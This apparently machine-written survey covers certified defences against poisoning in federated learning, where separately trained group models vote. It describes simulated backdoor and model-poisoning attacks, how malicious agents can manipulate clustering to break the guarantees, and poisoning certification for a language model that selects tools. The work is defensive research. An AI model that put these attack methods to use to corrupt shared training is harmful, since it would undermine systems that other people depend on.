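On the skewed version of MNIST, the single model needed about 1,000 rounds. Each round used a tenth of the agents, so an average agent took part in 100. A group model has to fit the data of only two agents and converged in fewer than 100 rounds. Cao and colleagues therefore stopped training the group models after 100 rounds, with both agents taking part every time, so each agent did as much work as the average agent did for the single model. Certified accuracy with 100 malicious agents was 73%, just below the 74% that longer training could reach.

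The total is the same, but the demands on each agent differ. A single model can be trained without any particular phone in a given round because there are 999 others. In a group of two, both phones have to be available for all 100 rounds, and if one drops out, the group loses half its data.

The 2021 design required far more training from each agent. Each MNIST agent belonged to five groups on average, so it would take part in 15,000 rounds at the 3,000 rounds listed for that experiment. In the phone data, each person's phone belonged to 29 pairs and training ran for 5,000 rounds, so each phone would take part in 145,000. The 2022 experiments with separate groups had each agent help train only one model, for 200 rounds.

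Hashing is a practical problem when groups are this small, because it leaves some groups with one agent or none. If 1,000 agents fall into 500 groups at random, about 135 groups have just one agent and about 68 have none. When *CARVY-FL* tested FLCert-D, it put one agent into each group beforehand and hashed only the rest, so no group was empty.

### What answering costs

After training, the system must store all $N$ models and run each one for every answer. The network that Cao and colleagues used for MNIST has about 441,000 parameters, which take up 1.8 megabytes at four bytes each. Five hundred such networks take up about 880 megabytes. A server can hold that easily, but it is a lot for a phone app, which would also have to do 500 times as much computation to read one digit as a single model would.

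Cao and colleagues consider the amount of computation acceptable because the models can run in parallel, compression can make them smaller, and a few hundred are enough for high certified accuracy. Running the models in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the total computation. Their argument is convincing for networks of this size, which are tiny by current standards.

### Larger models

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published measurement of certified accuracy for groups of agents that train a large model together. The largest models in the 2022 experiments were a 20-layer image network and a two-layer language model. *CARVY-FL*, from August 2026, uses a network with two convolutional layers and leaves more complex models to future work.

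The closest evidence comes from votes among language models trained on separate parts of a data set. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, taught a model with a billion parameters to choose the right tool for a request, such as a program that makes a bank transfer. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 parts of 100 and adapted one copy of the model to each part. To save computation, they trained only a small set of added parameters.

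The vote chose the correct tool in 67% of the test cases, compared with 40% for the original model without extra training. For the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 of the 50,000 training examples (0.5%) to make the vote produce a different valid tool call of the attacker's choice. That is almost the maximum for 500 voters. The median is not a certified accuracy, because it includes cases in which the vote was wrong. Ghitu and Wicker don't compare the vote with a single model trained on all the examples, so the loss of clean performance is unknown.

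A hundred examples per model were probably enough because all 500 copies started from the same trained model. The guarantee does not cover that original model, so an attacker who had corrupted it could affect every vote.

Running the models one after another on a single graphics processor raised the time for an answer from 0.3 seconds to 150 seconds. With enough processors in parallel, it would return to 0.3 seconds. Ghitu and Wicker also tried adapting only the last three of the model's 16 layers, so that all the copies share the first 13. This made answers about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median number of examples an attacker would have to change fell to 163.

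Guarantees for free text were much weaker. Another experiment used a set of human preferences between pairs of answers, split into 20 parts, to train models with one to four billion parameters to give the preferred kind of answer. The models voted on each token, a word or piece of a word. With one poisoned example, the first token provably stayed the same for 86% to 95% of prompts, depending on the model. With nine, this fell to between 10% and 46%, but adding a run-off between the top two tokens raised it to between 42% and 62%.

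The first token is also the easiest to protect. A passage, like a sequence of actions, is only as secure as its least secure step, because one changed token alters the context for all the later ones. With a plain vote, the guarantee covered on average about the first six tokens of an answer when one example was poisoned, and less than one token when nine were.

The same count would apply to groups of agents, but their models might not agree as often, because Ghitu and Wicker split a single data set into parts, while real agents may hold very different data.

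## Measured effect of who is grouped with whom when agents hold different data

Agents often hold very different data, because people photograph different things and hospitals treat different patients. Assigning agents to groups by a hash of their user ID doesn't account for these differences. If the groups are small, some will have no examples of certain classes, and their models will vote wrongly on those classes even when every agent is honest.

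*CARVY-FL* tests an extreme case with 100 agents, 20 of each of five types. The first type has only images of the digits 0 and 1, the second only 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9.

### Groups that have never seen a 4

Suppose a hash spreads these agents over 20 groups. Only about two groups should contain all five types, and about seven should have no agent with images of a 4. If the other 13 models all classify a 4 correctly and the seven all output the same wrong digit, the vote is 13–7 and the certified security level is 3, or 2 if the wrong digit has the lower index. A different hash could easily leave five or nine groups without images of a 4. With nine, the vote is 11–9 and the level falls to 1 or 0.

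This explains why the guarantee can depend so much on the hash when there are few groups and the data are sharply divided. *CARVY-FL* credits Cao and colleagues with finding this instability, but the test Cao and colleagues ran, with 500 groups and a milder skew, showed little variation.

### Why grouping similar agents makes the vote worse

One established way to handle differences in agents' data is to group agents whose data suit a common model, as in *Clustered Federated Learning* (Sattler, Müller and Samek, 2019). Each group then gets a specialised model. This works well if each agent uses its own group's model, but not if all the models vote on every input.

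Suppose one group has data for only the digits 0 and 1, and another for only 2 and 3. Given an image of a 2 that looks rather like a 1, the first group's model predicts 1 and the second group's predicts 2. The lowest-index rule breaks the tie in favour of 1, which is wrong. More training would not help, because neither group has examples of both 1s and 2s from which to learn the difference.

*CARVY-FL* includes this arrangement as a baseline, using the agents' true types to form the groups. With 20 groups of five similar agents and 50 images per agent, accuracy on MNIST was 26.7% without any attack. Only four of the 20 models were trained on any given digit. The other 16 form four blocks of four, and the models in each block choose between the two digits they were trained on. Many votes therefore end in a tie, which goes to a 0 or a 1.

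The results for five groups, one per type, support this explanation. No label receives more than one vote in this case, so the answer is always 0 or 1 and the vote should be right on a fifth of a balanced test set. The area under a straight line from 20% at $m=0$ to zero at $m=1$ is 10, and the measured score was 9.99.

### Building groups that mix the types

*CARVY-FL* does the opposite and puts different agents together. It has four steps:

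1. The server sends every agent the same starting model. Each agent trains it for one pass over its own data and returns the update. The server compresses each update to 20 numbers and sorts the updates into clusters with X-means, an extension of the K-means method that also chooses the number of clusters. Agents with the same classes tend to send similar updates, so the clusters should match the types, although the server never sees any data.
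2. The server shuffles each cluster and forms groups by repeatedly taking one agent from every cluster that still has any. With five clusters of 20, this gives 20 groups of five, and every group has all ten digits.
3. Each group trains its own model.
4. The models hold a plurality vote, as in FLCert-D.

The third step needs some care, because the agents within a mixed group pull the model in different directions. An agent that has only 0s and 1s will move its copy towards answering 0 or 1 to everything. The method *SCAFFOLD* (2019) counteracts this drift by changing each local step to

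$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta\,\big(\nabla \ell_i(w_i) - c_i + c\big),$$

where $\ell_i$ is agent $i$'s error on its own data and $\eta$ the step size. The term $c_i$ estimates the slope that the agent's own data usually produce, and $c$ is the corresponding estimate for all the agents training together. Subtracting one and adding the other makes the step resemble one based on everyone's data. If every $c_i$ stays at zero, the method reduces to FedAvg. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) describes the ideal correction as the one that makes each agent's corrected slope zero at the common optimum, so that all of them settle there. In the mixed groups, each group keeps its own $c$, so the correction does not carry information from one group to another.

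Mixing agents is an older idea than its use for voting. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Heterogeneous Federated Learning via Grouped Sequential-to-Parallel Training*, also cluster agents and take one from each cluster, but to make a single model more accurate. They show that finding the best possible mixture is computationally intractable in general, and that the shortcut comes close to it. With $L$ clusters of equal size, the expected squared distance between a group's average class counts and those of the whole population is at most

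$$\frac{1}{L^2}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sigma_l^2,$$

where $\sigma_l$ bounds how far any agent in cluster $l$ lies from the cluster's centre. Tight clusters therefore give nearly identical groups. Their scheme would not support a certificate, because it forms new groups in every round and merges all the results, so a malicious agent can reach everything. It also has agents report their class counts, which *CARVY-FL* avoids. *FedLECC* (2026) likewise uses clusters to keep the agents selected for training diverse, again for the sake of accuracy.

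### Certified accuracy with mixed and hashed groups

The main tests used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with 50, 100, 200 or 500 training images per agent and ten runs for each setting. On MNIST with 50 images per agent and no attack, mixed and hashed groups had similar accuracy (90.2% and 89.7%), but mixed groups had much larger vote gaps. The table gives the largest number of malicious agents at which certified accuracy stayed above each threshold.

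| Certified accuracy above | Mixed groups | Hashed groups |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 2 |
| 60% | 9 | 3 |
| 40% | 9 | 4 |
| 20% | 9 | 5 |

Nine is close to the limit of half the groups, and it requires at least 19 of the 20 models to agree. At least that many agreed on the correct answer for more than 60% of the test images.

*CARVY-FL* claims in its abstract that mixed groups tolerate nearly twice as many malicious agents as hashed ones. That matches the result at the 20% threshold, but the ratio is 2.5 at 80% and 3 at 60%. On Fashion-MNIST, mixed groups tolerated up to about twice as many.

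The guarantee was also more stable on MNIST, where certified accuracy varied between runs by about one percentage point, compared with ten for hashed groups at $m=4$. On Fashion-MNIST, the clustering failed in one run out of ten with 50 images per agent and one out of ten with 500. In these runs, X-means put different types in the same cluster, and the server formed 25 groups instead of 20. Each type has only 20 agents, so at least five groups lacked any given type. These runs raised the standard deviation to 15.0 and 13.3 points, higher than with hashing, but they still had higher certified accuracy than hashed groups at every $m$.

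All the methods in the comparison used the drift correction, so it cannot explain why mixed groups did better than hashed ones. Group size also differed, because mixed groups had exactly five agents each and hashed groups had about five on average. Equal size alone is not enough, since the groups of similar agents also had exactly five members and did far worse. But the comparison did not include random groups of equal size, so it doesn't fully isolate the effect of mixing. It also did not test the methods without the drift correction, which mixed groups may depend on more than the others because their members differ most from one another.

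### How many groups to mix

Another set of tests varied the number of groups, with 500 MNIST images per agent. The scores are again areas under the certified accuracy curve.

| Groups | Mixed | Hashed | Similar agents together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 230 | 221 | 10 |
| 10 | 419 | 335 | 11 |
| 20 | 853 | 413 | 12 |
| 25 | 706 | 372 | 13 |
| 33 | 511 | 356 | 29 |
| 50 | 220 | 245 | 15 |
| 80 | 28 | 95 | 24 |

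With five groups of about 20 agents, assigning agents by hash rarely leaves a group without one of the five types, so mixing the types adds little. Mixing helps most with 20 groups, the largest number for which every group can have all five types. With 50 or 80 groups, hashing does better than mixing on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. One possible reason is that hashing makes some groups larger than average, and the training data in these groups covers more of the digits.

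The server makes as many groups as there are agents in the largest cluster. This gives the best number of groups here because all the types are equally common, but it could make the vote fail if they were not. Suppose 60 of the 100 agents have only 0s and 1s and each of the other four types has ten agents. The server would form ten groups with all five types and 50 single-agent groups with only 0s and 1s. At most ten models could recognise a 7, while at least 25 would agree on either 0 or 1, so the vote would be wrong on every digit from 2 to 9 even without an attack. A server could avoid this by fixing a smaller number of groups and spreading each type evenly over them. *CARVY-FL* leaves unequal classes to future work.

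### Simulated backdoor attacks

The attack tests used 500 images per agent, and the malicious agents tried to plant a backdoor. Each malicious agent took 100 images from each of the nine classes other than 0, stamped a three-by-three-pixel square in the bottom right corner, labelled them all 0, and trained only on these images. It then multiplied its update by the ratio of all agents to malicious agents in its group, so that averaging would not dilute the attack. The attack success rate is the share of stamped test images, excluding those of class 0, that the system labels 0.

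Mixed groups lowered the attack success rate compared with hashed groups. With six malicious agents, the rate was about 15% lower on MNIST and 10% lower on Fashion-MNIST. With eight, it was about 50% lower on MNIST and 40% lower on Fashion-MNIST. Attacks on a single model trained by all the agents had a success rate of nearly 100% with only one to three malicious agents.

With ten or eleven malicious agents, mixed groups sometimes did worse. The tests spread the malicious agents over as many mixed groups as possible, so ten of them captured ten groups, exactly half. The attacker also won any tie, because ties went to the label with the lowest index and the target label was 0. Assigning agents by hash placed ten malicious agents in only 8.7 groups on average. The comparison therefore disadvantaged the mixed groups, though this is fair if attackers can influence which groups they join.

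The improvement of "about 11%" in the abstract combines all these cases. It compares the area between the success rate and 100% over the tested numbers of malicious agents. On MNIST, this area was 877 for mixed groups and 789 for hashed ones. On Fashion-MNIST, the gain was 14.9%. These are averages, and the benefit varied with the number of malicious agents. It was large at eight and could disappear at ten.

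### Can a malicious agent regroup the others?

Mixed groups break Levine and Feizi's rule that poisoning one item must not move another to a different group, because each agent's group depends on the updates of all the other agents.

Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 form one cluster and agents 4, 5 and 6 another. Taking one agent from each cluster in order gives the groups {1, 4}, {2, 5} and {3, 6}. If agent 1 is malicious and imitates the updates of the second cluster, that cluster's list becomes 4, 5, 6, 1, and the groups become {2, 4}, {3, 5}, {6} and {1}. None of the original groups remains, so one malicious agent may change every vote, while the proof assumes it can change only one. Agent 6 also trains alone, without any data of the other type.

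A malicious agent may even push honest agents into the wrong cluster. Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra (2019), in *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms*, prove that this can happen with K-means. The centre of a cluster is the average of its members. If a point $x$ leaves a cluster of $r$ points with centre $c$, the centre moves away from $x$ by

$$\frac{\lVert x-c\rVert}{r-1},$$

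and a point near the boundary may now be closer to the other centre. In a test with 400 recorded hand postures, altering one of them moved four unaltered ones to the other cluster. The altered point was not an outlier, so discarding extreme values would not have caught it. *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering* (2020) later moved at least as many points with smaller changes. Such attacks need points near a boundary. On MNIST, where X-means identified the types correctly in every run, they may be hard to carry out, but the six-agent example does not require them.

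*CARVY-FL* acknowledges that, unlike with hashing, attackers can manipulate their updates to influence which cluster they join, and it calls this a disadvantage. It responds that certified accuracy already assumes the worst placement of malicious agents, and that the attack tests spread them widely. This response covers the placement of malicious agents but doesn't address the honest agents they displace.

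The guarantee still holds for agents that the attacker takes over after the server has fixed the groups. A weaker guarantee holds even if some agents were malicious from the start. If the vote gap is large enough, the groups the server formed give the same answer as they would if those agents had trained honestly after sending their first update. But that answer could be wrong, because the attacker may have arranged for many groups to lack a class. The certified accuracies above were measured on groups formed when all agents were honest, so they are not a lower bound for a system that attackers joined before the grouping.

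Clustering methods that resist malicious agents could reduce the danger. *Byzantine-Robust Clustered Federated Learning* (Tao, Yang and Kulkarni, 2023) uses the median and the trimmed mean to identify the clusters of honest agents during an attack. *Provably Personalized and Robust Federated Learning* (2023) presents a clustering procedure with a near-optimal error rate under attack. But the original certificate requires every group without a malicious agent to keep exactly the same members, so a small error rate is not enough. Even if the honest agents were clustered perfectly, a malicious agent could still change those groups by joining a different cluster, because this can change the order in which the server assigns the other agents to groups.

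## Simulated attacks on grouped and ungrouped training

Researchers program some agents to attack, train the system with them and measure its accuracy or reward. This shows how much harm a particular attack does, which certified accuracy doesn't measure. Researchers can include far more malicious agents than the proofs allow and compare the vote with a single model trained by all the agents. But the results apply only to the attacks they try.

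### Five base rules on handwritten digits

In 2022, Cao and colleagues ran such tests on the skewed version of MNIST, with 1,000 agents and 200 groups. They tried averaging, Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and FLTrust, each with a single model and with the vote.

The malicious agents knew all the honest agents' updates and tried to lower general accuracy with attacks designed for the particular rule used to merge updates. Against averaging, they forced the merged update to zero, so a model with even one malicious agent learned nothing. In separate tests, they planted a backdoor meant to make the system read any image with a small trigger as a 0.

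In general, a single model did at least as well as the vote when few or no agents were malicious, and the vote did better when many were. This makes sense because a group of five agents has only about 300 training images, while a single model learns from all 60,000, and a robust rule can tolerate a few bad updates. The exception was FLTrust, which withstood the attacks with or without groups, probably because the server compares every update with one from its own clean data. Grouping still adds a guarantee to FLTrust but showed no practical benefit in these tests.

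The attack on averaging shows that the vote can stay correct well beyond what its certificate guarantees. If 100 agents are malicious, randomly hashing all agents into 200 groups leaves about 121 groups with no malicious agents. When at least 101 of those 121 groups' models read an image correctly, the vote is right whatever the other groups do. The certificate, however, covers 100 malicious agents only if the clean vote is unanimous and the answer has the lowest index, so it can protect only images read as 0.

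### Seven attacks that mostly failed and one that worked

*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) tests the vote against more attacks. It adds 240 fake agents to 1,200 honest ones and divides them all into ten groups. The paper compares its own attack with seven earlier ones. Five of the earlier attacks are given all the honest agents' updates, which a real attacker would rarely have. The paper's own attack needs neither those updates nor any knowledge of the defence.

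The table gives the percentage of test inputs that each system got wrong. Purchase is a set of shopping records that a model sorts into 100 types of customer.

| Data set | Vote, no attack | Vote, worst of seven earlier attacks | Vote, new attack | Single model with trimmed mean, no attack | Single model, worst of seven | Single model, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.3 | 6.5 | 88.1 | 2.1 | 11.3 | 88.7 |
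| Fashion-MNIST | 17.5 | 24.2 | 71.9 | 15.4 | 28.3 | 85.4 |
| Purchase | 18.3 | 40.1 | 43.6 | 8.4 | 70.0 | 53.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 37.9 | 61.6 | 90.0 | 34.7 | 67.7 | 90.0 |

On MNIST with 240 fake agents, the vote easily withstood the seven earlier attacks, but under the eighth it did little better than random guessing, which gets 90% of the digits wrong. The single model with FLTrust had looked robust in 2022, but its error rate rose from 3.4% to 88.7%.

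Under most attacks, the vote did somewhat better than the single model with the trimmed mean, but it was not always the best defence. On Purchase, a single model with FLAME had an error rate of only 28.1% under the new attack. FLAME is a rule that discards updates pointing in unusual directions, shrinks large ones and adds noise.

These results are consistent with the proof, which covers at most five malicious agents when there are ten groups. Here, each group had about 24 malicious agents on average. In further tests on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of fake agents, 60 were enough to defeat the vote. Even the smallest number tested, 12, was above the certified limit.

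More groups would have raised that limit. With the 1,440 agents split into 720 pairs, an answer could be certified against all 240 fake agents if 600 of the 720 models agreed on it. But on MNIST, each pair would have only 100 training images.

### Reinforcement learning: three tasks and five attacks

Fang and colleagues ran their 2025 experiments on three simulated tasks. Cart Pole and Lunar Lander have discrete actions. In Cart Pole, the policy earns one point per step, up to 500. The third task, Inverted Pendulum, is a balancing task similar to Cart Pole, but it has continuous actions and a maximum reward of 1,000.

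The default setup had 30 agents, nine of them malicious, divided into five groups. Each agent collected 5,000 trajectories during training, or 10,000 in Lunar Lander. The policies were small neural networks with two hidden layers. The reported reward is an average over ten test episodes.

The main comparison used averaging, the trimmed mean, the median and FedPG-BR as base rules. FedPG-BR, which was made for reinforcement learning, averages the updates that are close to the median of all updates, then combines the result with an update from trajectories that the server collects itself. The Cart Pole experiments also included FLAME and the geometric median.

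The malicious agents used five attacks:

- In the random action attack, they act at random while collecting their trajectories.
- In the random noise attack, they send random numbers as updates.
- The Trim attack shifts each parameter of the merged update separately.
- The Shejwalkar attack tries to move the merged update as far as possible.
- The Normalized attack, which Fang and colleagues introduced, tries to change the direction of the merged update as much as possible.

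Unless stated otherwise, the attacker knew every agent's update and the base aggregation rule.

Without groups, the Normalized attack greatly reduced rewards. In Lunar Lander, the reward of a policy trained with the median fell from 219.3 to −33.3. In Cart Pole, the reward with FedPG-BR fell from 500 to 101.4, and none of the other four attacks seriously harmed that rule. Even when the attacker knew only the malicious agents' own updates, the reward fell to 242.6. Simpler attacks could also work against other rules. In Inverted Pendulum, agents that acted at random lowered the reward with the trimmed mean to 152.7.

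With five groups, FedPG-BR reached a reward of 500 in Cart Pole under the Normalized attack, and the trimmed mean reached 1,000 in Inverted Pendulum under the random action attack. Fang and colleagues report that the vote, or the geometric median for continuous actions, withstood all five attacks with every robust base rule they tried. The defence remained vulnerable when the groups used plain averaging.

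Without an attack, grouping lowered rewards little or not at all. In Inverted Pendulum, the grouped policies with the trimmed mean scored 1,000, the same as a single policy trained with averaging. For the other tasks and robust rules, Fang and colleagues describe the rewards without an attack as comparable to those of averaging. However, Cart Pole and Inverted Pendulum have a maximum reward, so if a policy already reaches it, more data could improve the policy without raising its score. Data were also plentiful, since six agents together collected at least 30,000 trajectories. Grouping could lower rewards more on harder tasks or with less data.

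They also varied the set-up in Cart Pole:

- With three, five or seven groups, three robust base rules matched the clean reward of averaging under the attacks. The certificate allows at most one, two or three malicious agents in these cases, so the measured results don't reflect the differences in the guarantee.
- With 40% of the agents malicious, the rewards were still similar to those of averaging without an attack.
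- With 30 to 90 agents and five to nine groups, the scheme remained robust when 30% of the agents were malicious. In the largest test, this meant 27 malicious agents, while nine groups can certify at most four.
- When the agents received slightly different rewards for the same action, the grouped policies still withstood the attacks. A single policy trained with FedPG-BR scored below 100 under the Normalized attack.

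### A later attack with two malicious agents in every group

In *When to Intervene?*, Zheng and Chen (2026) tested a newer attack on a similar arrangement. They used 30 agents in five groups of six, with exactly two malicious agents in each group. Their attack interferes only in states where the current policy is very unsure which action to take, about 5.7% of the states in Lunar Lander. The group policies may well disagree in such states too, and then a few changed votes are enough to change the action.

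The table shows how much the attack reduced the reward, averaged over three runs. In Acrobot, a policy swings a two-part arm up to a certain height and loses a point for every step it takes, up to 500.

| Base rule | Lunar Lander, grouped | Lunar Lander, single | Acrobot, grouped | Acrobot, single | Cart Pole, grouped | Cart Pole, single |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 79.9 | −57.2 | 120.5 | 351.2 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
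| FedPG-BR | 218.8 | 288.0 | 194.8 | 70.6 | 110.6 | 114.3 |
| Median | 175.8 | 434.4 | 151.2 | 284.9 | 8.8 | 42.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 174.0 | 193.4 | 324.0 | 313.0 | 66.4 | 5.9 |

Grouping reduced the damage in seven of the 12 comparisons. It helped in all three tasks with the median, but results with the other rules were mixed. A negative number means the attacked policy did better than the clean one.

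The averages are rough because they come from only three runs. FedPG-BR's average loss of 218.8 in Lunar Lander comes from losses of 148, 137 and 371. In Cart Pole, the grouped trimmed mean lost 184 points in one run and none in another. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, but the large losses in Lunar Lander and Acrobot show that grouping robust rules doesn't reliably stop this attack.

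When Zheng and Chen interfered at random moments instead of in chosen states, the average loss in Lunar Lander with grouped FedPG-BR fell by about half, to 115.9. However, the random attack did more damage in one of the three runs.

They also tried to defend the grouped system by checking each agent's updates over many rounds. The better of two methods reduced the median loss in Lunar Lander from 148 to 38 and detected about 98% of the malicious updates. It also rejected 23% to 32% of the honest updates, and the clean reward fell to 88.6% of its usual value. In one run, the loss from the attack was still 82 points.

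### Why the damage can be smaller than the proof allows

In the MNIST tests with ten groups, the guaranteed accuracy with 240 fake agents was zero. Measured accuracy was at least 93.5% under the seven earlier attacks and about 12% under the new one, so the gap between measured and guaranteed accuracy depends heavily on the attack.

One source of the gap is that malicious agents may share a group, but this can't explain Fang and colleagues' results. If nine of 30 agents are malicious and each group has six members, a given group has no malicious members only 9% of the time. On average, more than four of the five groups have at least one.

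The base aggregation rule must have helped there, because the grouped policies failed with averaging and succeeded with robust rules. But it is only part of the explanation, because the same robust rules failed with a single policy, where the share of malicious agents was also 30%.

Grouping may have helped by making the share of malicious agents uneven across groups. When agents are divided randomly into five equal groups, about two groups have at most one malicious agent, and another two have exactly two. Robust rules are more likely to produce a sound policy in these groups, and three sound policies are enough to win the vote. Zheng and Chen removed this advantage by giving every group the same share of malicious agents as the whole system, and grouping then helped less consistently. They also used a different attack, so this comparison doesn't show how much the placement of malicious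 agents mattered.

An uneven division can also favour the attacker. With 12 malicious agents, about a third of random divisions would produce three or more groups, out of five, in which at least half the members are malicious. The good rewards that Fang and colleagues measured with 40% malicious agents may therefore depend partly on how the agents happened to be divided.

Finally, a captured group may not vote as the attacker would like. The proof assumes that all captured groups switch to the same rival action, but the Normalized attack is designed only to turn the merged update away from its honest direction. Two damaged policies may make mistakes in different states, and Cart Pole has only two actions, so even a poor policy may still choose the right one.

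Zheng and Chen's results suggest that coordination can make an attack more harmful. In Cart Pole with FedPG-BR, the attack lowered the score by an average of 110.6 points when it steered all five groups towards the same action, but by only 55.0 when it steered three towards one action and two towards the other. These are averages of three runs, and the largest losses were similar in both cases. In Lunar Lander, no more than two groups had the same target action, so an attack that coordinates all five might do more harm than the table shows.

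### From simulation to use

All these experiments are simulations. Cao and colleagues, for instance, trained the models for all their agents on a single server with ten graphics processors. They mention Google's Gboard phone keyboard, which uses federated learning to predict the next word, but they don't claim that it uses groups and a vote. Fang and colleagues and Zheng and Chen don't name a deployed system that uses the defence either.

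The setting would affect how useful the guarantee is. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* notes that fake agents are a threat mainly where anyone can join, as with phones. Banks and hospitals usually have to pass checks before joining, which makes it easier to limit the number of malicious agents. But there are also fewer banks and hospitals, and ten hospitals split into five pairs could certify an answer against at most two malicious members.
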